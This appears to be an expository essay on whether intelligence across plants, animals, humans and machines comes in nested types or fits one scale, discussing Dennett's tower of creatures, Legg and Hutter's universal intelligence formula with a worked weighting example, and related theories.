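# Types of intelligence and the problem of a single scale for plants, animals, humans and machines

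## What it means to grade, sort or rank intelligence

People use the word intelligence for whatever lets a creature, or lately a machine, cope well with the problems it faces. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have spent more than a century trying to compare the intelligence of very different things, and they hold three main views. Some think that intelligence comes in types, such as reacting, learning from experience and learning from others, and that each type builds on the one before. Some think that a single scale could in principle cover every intelligent thing, from a worm to a computer. Others see only a profile, a list of separate abilities that cannot fairly be combined into one number. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, writing on biological intelligence, also find little consensus on what intelligent behaviour consists of or how to assess it.

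A pea plant's tendril curls round a stick that it touches. A honeybee learns which colour of flower holds nectar and goes back to it. A raven can get food that hangs from a branch on a string. Halina's *Kinds of Intelligence* describes one that looked the situation over for a minute, pulled up a length of string with its beak, pinned it under a foot and pulled again until it got the food. A four-year-old child can ask why the raven did that. A chess program can do none of these things, but it beats every living human at chess.

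People who ask whether a pea, a bee, a raven or a child is more intelligent may be asking any of four questions. One is whether something, such as the pea, has intelligence at all, which requires a threshold. Another is how much it has, as when someone wonders how far the child has come since last year, and this requires something like a unit. A third is what type of intelligence it has. Someone who says that the bee learns while the pea merely reacts is sorting them without ranking them, just as a library can shelve French and Welsh books separately without putting either language on top. The fourth is how they rank. Putting the raven above the bee requires a rule for ordering them, but not units.

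IQ changed from a measure of amount to a measure of position. The early quotient divided a child's mental age by its actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Testers now fit a whole group's scores to a bell curve centred on 100, so an IQ gives a person's position in that group. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that such a number would be little use for machines, because some machines might outperform others many thousands of times over and every advance in technology would shift the whole group. They wanted an absolute measure, which required a definition of intelligence.

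### Three working definitions

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions by psychologists and their professional bodies and kept what they had in common: an individual dealing with its surroundings, some kind of success, and situations it could not have foreseen. Their resulting definition is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts, so people, flies and robots all qualify. Reasoning, planning and memory matter only if they help the agent achieve its goals, and abilities that no human has could matter just as much. The definition excludes a mere store of facts, which is how Legg and Hutter answer the suggestion that a library might be intelligent. It also excludes a thinker with no goals, since nobody could observe its intelligence.

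Most of the trouble lies in the goals and the range of environments. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the goal, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. An agent may also do well in some environments and badly in others, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. They later set these weights with a formula, and much of the single-scale view depends on it. Time matters too, because an adult can do far more than a young child today, but the child may adapt faster. Legg and Hutter reason that solving a hard problem at once depends on experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying every possible answer, so they focus on how quickly an agent learns.

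In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, the psychologist Sternberg (2019) observes that nearly all definitions of intelligence centre on adapting to the environment, yet the usual tests measure something else. Among Yup'ik people in Alaska, Sternberg's research group met children who could drive a dog sled from one village to another across miles of frozen tundra without obvious landmarks. Most of their teachers would have died attempting the trip. If intelligence is adaptation to the environment, the children's skill is intelligence in the full sense, whatever their test scores.

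Taken literally, though, defining intelligence as adaptation would make cockroaches intelligent, since they have lasted roughly 300 million years. Sternberg therefore separates narrow adaptation, which is changing oneself to fit the environment, from broad adaptation, which also includes changing the environment to fit oneself and finding or making new environments. Cockroaches do little of either. The distinction is a bit convenient, since humans excel at both additions, but Sternberg also argues that a species that heats its own planet and breeds resistance to its own antibiotics is showing low adaptive intelligence, however well its members score on tests. One objection is that greed and short-sightedness are to blame, not stupidity. Sternberg answers that adaptive intelligence by definition requires behaviour that helps the species or its genes survive. That answer is consistent, but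 it settles the dispute only through his choice of definition. It also moves from what one child can do on a sled to what billions of people do together, and those may need separate measures.

The philosopher Ellen Fridland looks for a criterion of intelligence in learning. Her *Learning Our Way to Intelligence* (2015) counts a change as learning if it comes from experience or reasoning and contributes to the learner's goals. This gives two conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. The flexibility condition requires a change in behaviour, mental processing or representation, and the success condition requires that the change serve a goal. A driver who stops in the middle of the road to dance the mambo is flexible but does not meet the success condition. A student who answers "c" to every question on a multiple-choice test will sometimes succeed, but without flexibility, because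 the student would have chosen "c" even where it was wrong. Halina describes a similar case in nature. A desert ant that has found food hundreds of metres from its nest runs straight home, but if someone first carries it to another spot, it runs the distance and direction that would have been correct from the old one and searches for its nest there.

Fridland's criterion for intelligence can be met by past learning or by a capacity to learn in the future, so a gymnast past her peak still qualifies, as does an inborn ability that practice can improve. Fridland accepts that an all-knowing God does not qualify, because it would have nothing left to learn. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects more seriously that the criterion admits far too much, since fruit flies can learn to avoid electric shocks and perhaps even single neurons learn. Fridland responds by keeping all these cases, sorting them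 into levels and letting each theorist choose where to draw the line. She thinks that choice mostly reveals what people want intelligence to be.

The three definitions give different results for the five cases. Legg and Hutter's definition gives each of them some score, including the pea if reaching light counts as a goal, but the chess program scores very low because chess is only one environment. Sternberg's definition fits the pea and the bee fairly well but doesn't clearly apply to the program, which has no need to survive. Under Fridland's definition, much depends on how the program got its skill. A program that engineers trained on millions of games has learned, but one that searches through moves by fixed rules and keeps nothing from one game to the next has not, even if it plays the same moves.

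### Forms of learning and forms of order

Much depends on which changes count as learning, so learning needs to be distinguished from responsiveness. Responsiveness is adjusting behaviour to present conditions by means a system already has, with no lasting change from experience. For example, a person's pupils narrow in sunlight, but years of sunny days do not make the pupils better at narrowing.

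Individual learning, sometimes called adaptive learning, is a lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by its own experience. Its simplest form is habituation, a fading response to a repeated event that does not matter; people who move next to a railway soon stop waking for the trains. Classical conditioning is learning that one event predicts another, and instrumental conditioning is learning to repeat or drop an action because of its consequences. Legg and Hutter mention a cat that hides as soon as it hears the word "vet", which probably involves both kinds of conditioning. The cat has learned that the word predicts the trip, and if hiding has ever got it out of a trip, it will hide faster next time. Social learning is learning that depends on observing others or using what they have produced, so following a recipe counts even if the person who wrote it is long dead.

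A ranking can be a total order or a partial order. In a total order any two things can be compared, meaning that at least one ranks no higher than the other, as when a school class lines up by height. In a partial order only some pairs can be compared. In ancestry, for example, a grandmother comes before all her descendants, but neither of two cousins comes before the other. Both kinds of order are transitive, which means that if *a* ranks no higher than *b*, and *b* no higher than *c*, then *a* ranks no higher than *c*.

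School marks show what it takes to turn a partial order into a total one. Suppose one pupil gets 70 in mathematics and 50 in French, and another gets 60 and 80. If "better" means at least as good in every subject, neither pupil is better. A plain average puts the second ahead, 70 to 60. If mathematics counts four times as much as French, the first leads, 66 to 64. The marks do not determine the weights, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to choose them on other grounds.

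Types can also be ordered by nesting, in which everything that has a later type of ability also has the earlier ones, as everyone who can run a marathon can also walk a mile. Writers do not always make clear whether their types are nested. In *Towers and Trees*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) raises this problem about the best-known modern scheme, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's tower of creatures. He asks whether an animal that learns by trial and error leaves the class of creatures shaped by natural selection, or stays in it and joins a second class. Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett mostly wrote as if it left, and prefers to say that it stays. Even if the types are nested, the order covers only the types. If bees learn and peas do not, nesting puts the bee higher, but it does not rank a bee against a raven when both learn from experience.

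### From Aristotle's souls to the evolutionary tree

The idea of nested types goes back to the fourth century BC, when Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, arranged living things by the kind of soul they have, a soul being roughly the set of powers that makes a thing alive. Plants feed and grow, animals also sense, and humans also reason. Each kind potentially contains the one before it, as a square contains a triangle, but a living thing can have the earlier powers without the later ones. Aristotle thought one general definition of soul would explain little about such a series, and wanted to define the soul of each kind of living thing separately. Later thinkers extended the series into the ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*, which ranked all species in a single line from lowest to highest.

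Charles Darwin replaced the ladder with a tree of descent, but minds were a partial exception. He wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". The biologists Leadbeater and Thornton (2025) observe in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* that Darwin was discussing animal minds in terms of their likeness to the human mind, not as the many endpoints of separate histories. Darwin denied a difference in kind, but it does not follow that minds vary along one line, since two minds can differ by degree in many respects at once.

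George Romanes, Darwin's friend and student, assigned numbers to degrees of intelligence. In the scale that Tufts University's *Animal Cognition* reproduces, single-celled organisms are at level 8, molluscs at 19, fish at 21, the order of insects that includes bees at 24 and birds at 25. Apes and dogs share level 28, one step above monkeys, cats and elephants. Romanes also matched each animal level to a human age, so that bees correspond to an infant of five months, birds to one of eight months and dogs to one of fifteen. He listed the faculties that appear at each level, including "communication of ideas" and sympathy at the bees' level, dreaming and pride at the birds' and shame at the dogs'.

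One table thus gave every animal an amount, a type and a rank. Its basis was weak, because Romanes relied on anecdotes and assumed that animals have much the same mental experiences as people. Nothing ensured that the step from 24 to 25 was the same size as the step from 27 to 28, so the numbers could at best give an order.

The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan challenged the reliance on anecdotes. His rule of 1894, now known as Morgan's canon, forbids explaining an animal's act by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would account for it. Morgan's fox terrier could let itself out by lifting the latch of a gate with its head, and a passer-by might have thought the dog understood latches. Morgan had watched it open the gate by accident and then repeat the action. The canon made observers more careful, but it depends on a scale, because someone must first decide which faculties are higher.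 Halina finds that many researchers still withhold the word "intelligent" until they have ruled out inborn programs and learned associations, and argues that dividing animals this way badly underrates how flexible those supposedly simple processes can be.

The ladder of species survived in psychology into the 1960s. In 1965 M. E. Bitterman, who had been comparing how fish, turtles and pigeons learn, still wrote of what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". Four years later William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked the practice of testing, say, a rat, a cat and a monkey and reading the results as stages on the way to the human mind. That reading requires each animal to descend from the kind before it, but as Dewey (2007) points out in an online psychology textbook, no cat ever descended from a rat and no monkey from a cat; each has been evolving separately for millions of years. Living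 species are related as cousins, and the partial order of ancestry does not place one cousin above another.

This argument refutes the ladder as an account of evolutionary history. Species can still be ranked by performance, since such a ranking doesn't depend on descent. But psychologists who rank species this way must now explain what the score measures and why it matters, because they can no longer justify the order by evolution. Many of Hodos and Campbell's colleagues interpreted the conclusion more broadly. Tolman (1989) recalls the paper as an announcement that comparative psychology could have no theory of its own, and by 1971 another author was writing of the field's fall.

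Others tried to keep some kind of ladder. Greenberg defended a modified *scala naturae* made of "integrative levels", or grades of complexity, arguing that evolution does sometimes bring improvement. Thomas, a comparative psychologist, thought it might be impossible to validly compare how much intelligence different species have, because a difference in scores may come from something else, such as hunger or poor eyesight. Comparing types of intelligence was also difficult because the types had to be put in a meaningful order. To solve this, he proposed a hierarchy of learning skills that differ in kind and are meant to apply to every species. An animal's place in it depends on which skills the animal can master rather than on its supposed rung in evolution.

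## The view that intelligence comes in types that build on one another

Thomas was one of many who wanted to rank abilities instead of species. Writers in several fields have arrived at roughly the same sequence, in which all living things react to present conditions, some also learn from what happens to them, and a few also learn from others. This threefold division has no single author, and its versions differ. Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a version in the 1890s, and his canon depends on it. *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (Clatterbuck 2018) describes Morgan's three levels as blind instinct, then intelligence, which for him meant learning from experience, then reason. Morgan held that the higher faculties depend on the lower ones, both in the history of life and in the growth of each individual.

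That dependence is the best argument for the view. A creature that learns from its mistakes needs some inherited way to recognize them as mistakes. A creature that plans ahead needs information that it has inherited or learned. A creature that learns from others has to be able to learn. If this is right, the types could only have appeared in one order, and an animal that has a later type also has the earlier ones.

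### Dennett's four creatures

Daniel Dennett developed this idea most fully. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), he calls his scheme the Tower of Generate-and-Test. He thinks all improvement comes from producing variants and discarding the bad ones. The storeys of the tower differ in what varies, how the variants are tested, and the consequences of failing.

Darwinian creatures are the lowest level. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce a variety of organisms more or less blindly, and only some survive and breed. Each round of this takes a generation, and a bad variant means the loss of a whole life. The resulting behaviour can be elaborate and still be only responsiveness, as beavers' dam-building is. Beavers hate the sound of running water, and when Wilsson, a researcher, played recordings of it through loudspeakers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

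Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, vary their behaviour within their own lifetimes. They try different actions until one works and then repeat it, a process called instrumental conditioning. Dennett points out that some flexible creatures would have had no means of favouring their better actions, and so would have done no better than creatures with fixed behaviour. Others inherited reinforcers, such as a liking for certain tastes, that happened to go with useful actions. Animals that were drawn to harmful things and away from good ones soon died out. Natural selection therefore supplies the standard by which a Skinnerian creature judges its actions, so this second type of creature does build on the first. An animal that survives its errors can correct its behaviour in an afternoon, while its lineage would need many generations.

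Popperian creatures try out actions in their heads and discard the bad ones before doing anything. Dennett quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The creatures test actions against what Dennett calls an inner environment, and the test is only as good as the information about the outer world that this environment contains. Dennett points out that the inner environment can't be a small copy of the world, because a little hot stove in the head would have to be hot enough to burn the little finger that touched it.

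Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, stock their inner environments with things that others have designed, above all tools and words. Gregory's example was a pair of scissors, which takes intelligence to make and also gives intelligence to its users, because they no longer have to work out how to cut cloth neatly. Many people produce and test the variants, sometimes over centuries, so a newcomer gets the result without repeating the search. Some wild chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks they have prepared, while others live among termites and leave them alone. Dennett adds one more level for science, in which people make mistakes deliberately and in public so that others can correct them.

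Dennett admits that the tower is "outrageously oversimplified". He concludes from it that there is a scale that ranks the pig above the lizard, but that humans are off it altogether, because language lets each human brain draw on the work of millions of others. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a person with everything their culture has handed down against an animal that has mostly its own experience to go on. Whether the gap should be attributed to the human brain or to human culture depends on how much of that culture one counts as part of what is being ranked.

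### When a familiar food turns poisonous

A made-up case shows how each type of intelligence helps an animal. Suppose a hundred animals live on the berries of one kind of bush, and one spring a fungus infects the berries. The infected berries look the same as healthy ones but taste slightly musty. Each meal of them makes an animal ill a few hours later, and one meal in ten is fatal.

A pure responder eats whenever it is hungry. It may lose its appetite while it feels sick, but the sickness doesn't change its later behavior, so it goes back to the bush once it recovers. If each meal kills one in ten, only about 35 of the hundred are alive after ten meals (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If a few of them happened to be born with a dislike of musty tastes, after some generations the whole population would descend from them and avoid the berries, but a great many would have died first. If the fungus then disappeared,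 the population would go on refusing good food until selection slowly removed the dislike.

An individual learner connects the berries with the illness. If that takes three bad meals, about 73 of the hundred survive; if it takes one, 90 do. Learning from one meal is hard because the animal will also have drunk, slept and walked about in the hours before it fell ill, and any of these could be the cause. After a single bout of sickness, rats avoid the food whose smell or taste came before it, which is known as the Garcia effect. Even the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, avoids bacteria that have made it sick, as Godfrey-Smith reports. But a rat that catches an infection an hour after eating a harmless food may avoid that food afterwards.

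A creature that can simulate outcomes may never eat a bad berry if it knows something relevant. It might have seen a bird stagger away from the bush, or learned that other musty foods made it ill, and from that it can predict what the berries would do. But if its inner model contains nothing about fungus or mustiness, it will imagine the usual pleasant meal and eat them. Simulation lets a creature do more with what it knows, but it cannot replace that knowledge. It also takes time, and it can lead the creature to reject good berries that resemble bad ones.

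A copier does what its companions do. If they have already learned to avoid the bush, all hundred copiers could live without falling ill or having to think. If they are still eating the berries, the copier follows them and takes the same risk as the pure responder. Copying depends on somebody else having borne the risk or effort of getting up-to-date information. The anthropologist Alan Rogers built this weakness into a well-known model in 1988. Language helps, because a person who hears *why* the berries are dangerous can also work out when it is safe to go back.

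Which creature does best depends on the conditions in the story. If one berry were always fatal, no individual could learn from eating it, and the creatures would have to rely on inherited dislikes or on watching others die. If the fungus came and went every few days, an inherited dislike would be useless and copiers would often follow outdated habits. If the berries never changed, the responder would do as well as any other creature without having to learn. So a later type of intelligence does not guarantee greater success, even if it cannot exist without the earlier ones.

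### Three levels, and what rival definitions are about

The computer scientist Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* ("explorting" combines exploring and exploiting), starts from machines as much as from animals and also arrives at a sequence of three types. He begins with a rational agent, which "chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories, and goals". Immediate intelligence is what the mind of such an agent yields. Cumulative intelligence adds lifelong learning, where learning means turning sensations into memories and lifelong means that this continues alongside everything else the agent does. Most current machine learning only approximates this, because training finishes before the system is put to use. "Cumulative" refers here to what builds up over one lifetime, not to culture.

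Full-spectrum intelligence adds ten properties. The agent must be situated, aware, projective, general, affective, purposeful, linguistic, collaborative, socialized and educated. Several of these come close to what Dennett describes. "Projective" means able to generate possible futures, which is the Popperian ability, and "educated" means having memories that a society has judged to be accurate. But Rosenbloom puts planning ahead and learning from others on the same level, while Dennett puts them on separate levels. Rosenbloom also concedes that his list is somewhat ad hoc. It comes from earlier lists of what a humanlike mind needs, so humans would be expected to do well on it.

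Rosenbloom claims that people who define intelligence differently are often talking about different levels. The textbook definition by the computer scientists Russell and Norvig, doing the right thing given what one knows, is about immediate intelligence. The psychologist Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" is about cumulative intelligence. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, covers much of the full spectrum. Rosenbloom treats theories of multiple intelligences the same way. He matches Sternberg's practical intelligence to situated behaviour, creative intelligence to projection, and analytical intelligence to immediate intelligence with some awareness.

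Dividing intelligence into levels would turn many disputes about its definition into disputes about which level deserves the name. This fits Fridland, whose criterion is plainly about learning, better than it fits Legg and Hutter. Rosenbloom classes their definition as immediate intelligence with an added requirement of generality. But in developing it they cared a good deal about how quickly an agent learns, and an agent that learned nothing would do badly in most of their environments, so a definition can require learning without mentioning it. The levels also would not settle everything, because two people can agree that they are discussing learning and still disagree about whether a fruit fly's learning counts as intelligence.

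### Other ways to draw the sequence

The Israeli researchers Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, define a cognitive system as one that can learn, so for them a pure responder is not on the ladder at all. They divide up the space that Dennett's Skinnerian floor covers much more finely. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, lists their five steps:

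1. Nervous systems appear, and with them faster and better-targeted habituation and its opposite, sensitization, in which a response grows with repetition.
2. Animals with a central nervous system gain limited associative learning, in which they link simple stimuli and actions.
3. Some animals gain unlimited associative learning.
4. Some animals can imagine.
5. Humans use symbols and learn through culture.

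The middle step, unlimited associative learning, is the most important. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* describes it as learning in which an animal can form a practically unlimited number of links between stimuli and learn a practically unlimited number of actions through reward. Ginsburg and Jablonka also treat this ability as a marker for the first conscious animals, but the division of intelligence into types does not depend on that much bolder claim.

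In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) propose five steps based on how brains are wired. These are decentralized networks such as a hydra's, the centralized brain of a flatworm, the insect brain, where signals loop back, the layered brain of a bird, and the human brain, which they call reflective. They count a step as a transition when it changes what can evolve afterwards. Saberi finds that their list roughly matches Ginsburg and Jablonka's, and says that scholars agree that the evolution of cognition involved qualitative jumps.

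The philosopher Ruth Millikan (2008), in *Some Different Ways to Think*, takes Dennett's tower as a model but thinks the stages should be distinguished by the kind of inner representation a creature uses, not by how it learns. In the simplest kind, a single signal both represents how things are and directs what the animal does. When a fly passes a frog, a nerve signal registers where the fly is and fires the tongue in that direction, even if the frog is already full. A newborn rat pup similarly sucks at any nipple that touches its face. A few days later it sucks only when hungry, and at other times it registers the nipple as something it could suck. Millikan, following the psychologist James Gibson, calls this perceiving an affordance, a possibility for action.

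At higher levels, representations are not tied to one use. A honeybee carried to a new spot in its territory looks around and flies straight home, by a route it may never have flown. Millikan takes this as evidence that bees have a map, since remembered routes would not provide the shortcut. (The desert ant, which runs off in the wrong direction after a similar trip, apparently has no such map.) To use the map, the bee has to match a place on it with the place it sees, which Millikan counts as a simple inference. Representations of what leads to what, which a Popperian creature needs, come later still, and negation comes last. Bees can dance to show where nectar is, for example, but have no dance to show that a place lacks it.

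On this account, learning adds only details, because it affects how an animal's network of responses grows and not what kind of network it is. Millikan's stages also raise a problem for the idea of Popperian creatures. To reject a hypothesis, an animal must register that it was false, which requires representing two things as incompatible. An animal that expects a good meal and gets a stomach ache has had a bad experience, but it may not have noticed a contradiction. Millikan's *The Origin of Declarative Thought* (2025) suggests that only humans may think *that* something is so, whereas mice learn only how to do things. That seems stricter than the earlier paper, which credited bees with maps full of facts.

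Dennett's and Millikan's tests therefore classify the bee quite differently. By Dennett's test, a bee that learns which flowers provide food is a Skinnerian creature. By Millikan's earlier test, it reads maps and draws inferences. Writers agree much more widely that intelligence has stages than on what those stages are.

Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, gives the simplest argument for a fixed order. He divides intelligence into solving, which reduces uncertainty about the current step, and planning, which breaks a complicated goal into smaller ones and compares routes to it. Solving must come first, he argues, because a system that can solve may reach some goals without a plan, while one that can only pick the best route will never reach any. He applies this to all systems, from physical ones at the base to humans at the far end. Unlike Dennett, he stresses that being in a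 particular class does not make a system superior. Each system has its own *intelligence niche*, the range of goals, abilities and surroundings that matter to it, so the order describes which abilities had to come first.

### Degrees within a type, and order between types

People who sort intelligence into types can also recognize degrees within each type, and they usually want to. Within individual learning, for example, one animal may need fewer trials than another, learn a wider range of things, or connect a meal with an illness that follows after a longer delay. Rosenbloom treats each of his levels as an ideal that real agents approximate more or less closely. He calls an agent superhuman if it approximates some level better than humans do, so a machine could be superhuman at choosing its immediate actions and still learn nothing over its lifetime.

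Ordering the types themselves is another matter. Take responsiveness (R), individual learning (I) and social learning (S), and write T(*x*) for the set of types that *x* has. A natural rule says that *x* ranks at least as high as *y* if T(*x*) contains everything in T(*y*). If the types are nested, only three sets can occur:

{R} ⊂ {R, I} ⊂ {R, I, S}

Each set is contained in the next, so the rule can compare any two creatures, though many will tie. If the types were not nested, there could be a creature with {R, S} that copies others but learns nothing by itself. The rule could not rank it against a creature with {R, I}, so the order would be only partial. Whether the types are nested depends on which creatures exist, and Godfrey-Smith treats this as something to check branch by branch on the tree of life.

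Even if the types are nested, a ranking still has to combine type with degree. If type came first and degree only broke ties, an animal that copies others clumsily would outrank even the best solitary learner that doesn't copy. Nesting doesn't justify this, because it guarantees only that the copier has some individual learning, which may be far worse than the other animal's. Comparing the two overall requires weights, as comparing marks in mathematics and French did, and the order of the types doesn't supply them. A typed account can therefore confidently rank one creature above another only when the higher one has every type that the lower one has, at least as strongly.

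### How a creature gets from one type to the next

The sequence also needs an account of how it evolved, and Clatterbuck thinks Dennett left out an important part of it. She names four problems for anyone who explains the human mind through big steps. The explanation must show how one evolutionary event could produce so large a change, and why it didn't happen in other species. It must avoid chicken-and-egg problems, where two traits are each useless without the other. It must also show where the new variants that selection works on come from. All this has to fit into the roughly six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

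Clatterbuck finds Dennett fairly clear on how Darwinian creatures became Skinnerian ones. Neurons compete to form lasting connections, the connections that reward strengthens survive, and animals that find useful things rewarding leave more offspring. She has trouble with the step to Popperian creatures. Dennett holds that they need not understand their own inner models. But an animal that isn't acting gets no feedback from the world on its options, and without an inner observer, nothing in its head seems able to judge them either, so Clatterbuck asks what does the selecting.

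Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, admits that he "skimped" on the transitions. He calls all four creatures cartoons, closer to specifications of what a mind must achieve than to descriptions of how any animal achieves it. He sketches an answer, suggesting that in a rudimentary Popperian creature each option triggers an immediate good or bad feeling, and these feelings rank the options before the animal acts. The rat with the Garcia effect lies somewhere between two of these levels. It avoids danger after one lesson, as if it had consulted a model of the world, but it relies on a simpler substitute tied to smell, so an experimenter can easily fool it. Dennett thinks people do something similar when they dismiss an idea because they don't like the smell of it.

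The reply partly succeeds. It removes the inspector, because feelings shaped by natural selection and past rewards can do the sorting without anyone understanding them. It also shows that a simplified scheme can be useful, much as a map of the underground is useful without showing true distances. But if rats stand between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures, with easier and harder cases on either side, then the boundary between these two types is a matter of degree. Dennett accepts this and says he wants gradual change with plateaus. The claim that there are types then depends entirely on the plateaus, and he gives no test for telling a plateau from gradual change.

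Clatterbuck's worry about the last step is harder to answer. Words are supposed to explain how humans came to think so differently from other apes. But to benefit from a word like "hammer", a creature must already notice the regularity the word refers to, and must live among others who cooperate and use the word consistently. If the word refers to an abstract relation, the ability to grasp such relations seems to have come first, and that ability is much of what words were meant to explain. Dennett replies that cooperation, shared attention and language could have developed together from primitive imitation. His only explanation for why this happened just once is that something in the social life of human ancestors may have favoured it.

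Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, doubt that the jumps are needed. They argue that advanced abilities can arise through small adjustments to basic learning, particularly to how an animal combines separate elements into larger units, or chunks, and links those chunks together. That would ease the problem of the big jump, since selection would only have to adjust existing learning mechanisms. Types could still exist, because small adjustments can add up to an ability that no simpler form of intelligence has, but the boundaries between them would be convenient divisions of a continuum. Barron and colleagues would answer that some changes matter more than others because they open up possibilities that no amount of tuning could have reached before.

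## The view that one scale can hold every agent

Sorting agents by type of intelligence can rank a bee above a pea, but it cannot rank a bee against a raven. Some researchers think one number could rank all three, along with people and chess programs. They start from the problems with tests made for one kind of creature. Legg and Hutter point out that some intelligence tests include remembering digits and doing sums, which are trivial for a computer. People who give IQ tests also assume that the person taking the test can do more than answer IQ questions, which may be false of a machine. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that did fairly well on many IQ tests, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recount in *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013).

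Separate intelligence tests for children and adults work well enough, but Legg and Hutter think this approach fails when the things being compared differ completely in their senses, speed and surroundings. They base their measure on computation instead. Every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so computation doesn't seem to belong to any one culture or species. They think such a measure can cover everything from the simplest learner to machines far more intelligent than humans.

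Legg and Hutter also separate the definition of intelligence from the test for it. They want the definition to be an ideal that tests can only approximate, like the mathematical definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness by a list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. More recently, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six candidate definitions, from IQ scores to the ability to predict, and concludes that one universal definition can serve for both humans and AI.

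### Legg and Hutter's formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. A player who notices that the coins are biased can change the guess and earn more. The environment determines what earns a reward, so it also sets the agent's goal.

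Their measure of an agent π, which they call its universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is one environment, meaning a rule that gives the chances of each next observation and reward.
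- E is the set of all environments whose chances a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it. An irregular string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as the string. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, because each bit could have taken two values.

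Legg and Hutter weight environments unequally for two reasons. The first is that there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The second is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but no examiner would accept that answer. Legg and Hutter want agents that favor simple patterns to do better on average, so they give simple environments more weight.

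Legg and Hutter want to measure good judgement on the available evidence rather than luck, so they accept that a sensible choice sometimes turns out badly. In one story, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player would say yes, not knowing that the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. An unintelligent player who had noticed no pattern might say no and survive.

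*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is unsympathetic to this use of Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. One reason to doubt it is that the razor is advice about which explanation to believe, which does not imply that success in simple environments matters most. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more specifically that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or below, although almost all environments have a complexity above 100.

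The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores about as low as an agent can without trying to fail. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, also scores very low, since it can only play chess. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations scores higher than Deep Blue. It scores higher still if it remembers two steps back, and higher again if it also looks two rewards ahead. At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity and its fit with past experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, but they suggest that people might not score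 that much higher than some learning programs, since so much of the human brain is specialized for the human senses.

### Two environments and three agents

To see how the weights work, suppose there are only two environments, the first with complexity 2 and the second with complexity 5. Their weights are then 2^(−2) = 1/4 and 2^(−5) = 1/32. Agent A is perfect in the first environment and poor in the second, B is fairly good in both, and C is worse than A and B in both.

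| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Υ with complexities 2 and 5 | Υ with complexities 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.256 | 0.081 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.178 | 0.244 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.041 |

A's score is 1.0 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/32 = 0.256, and B's is 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/32 = 0.178, so A beats B. The last column gives the scores with the two complexities swapped. B then beats A by 0.244 to 0.081, although neither agent has changed.

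The complexities could change places because they depend on the computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A computer language with a built-in command for circles can describe a world of circles very briefly, while another might need a long program. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, because a program can start with an interpreter that makes the new machine imitate the old one. A few extra bits hardly matter for a very long string. But Υ has the complexity in an exponent, so three extra bits divide an environment's weight by eight, and raising one environment's complexity by three bits while lowering the other's by three is enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. A leads whenever the first environment has more than 1.75 times the weight of the second, so even a one-bit difference in complexity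 can decide which agent is more intelligent.

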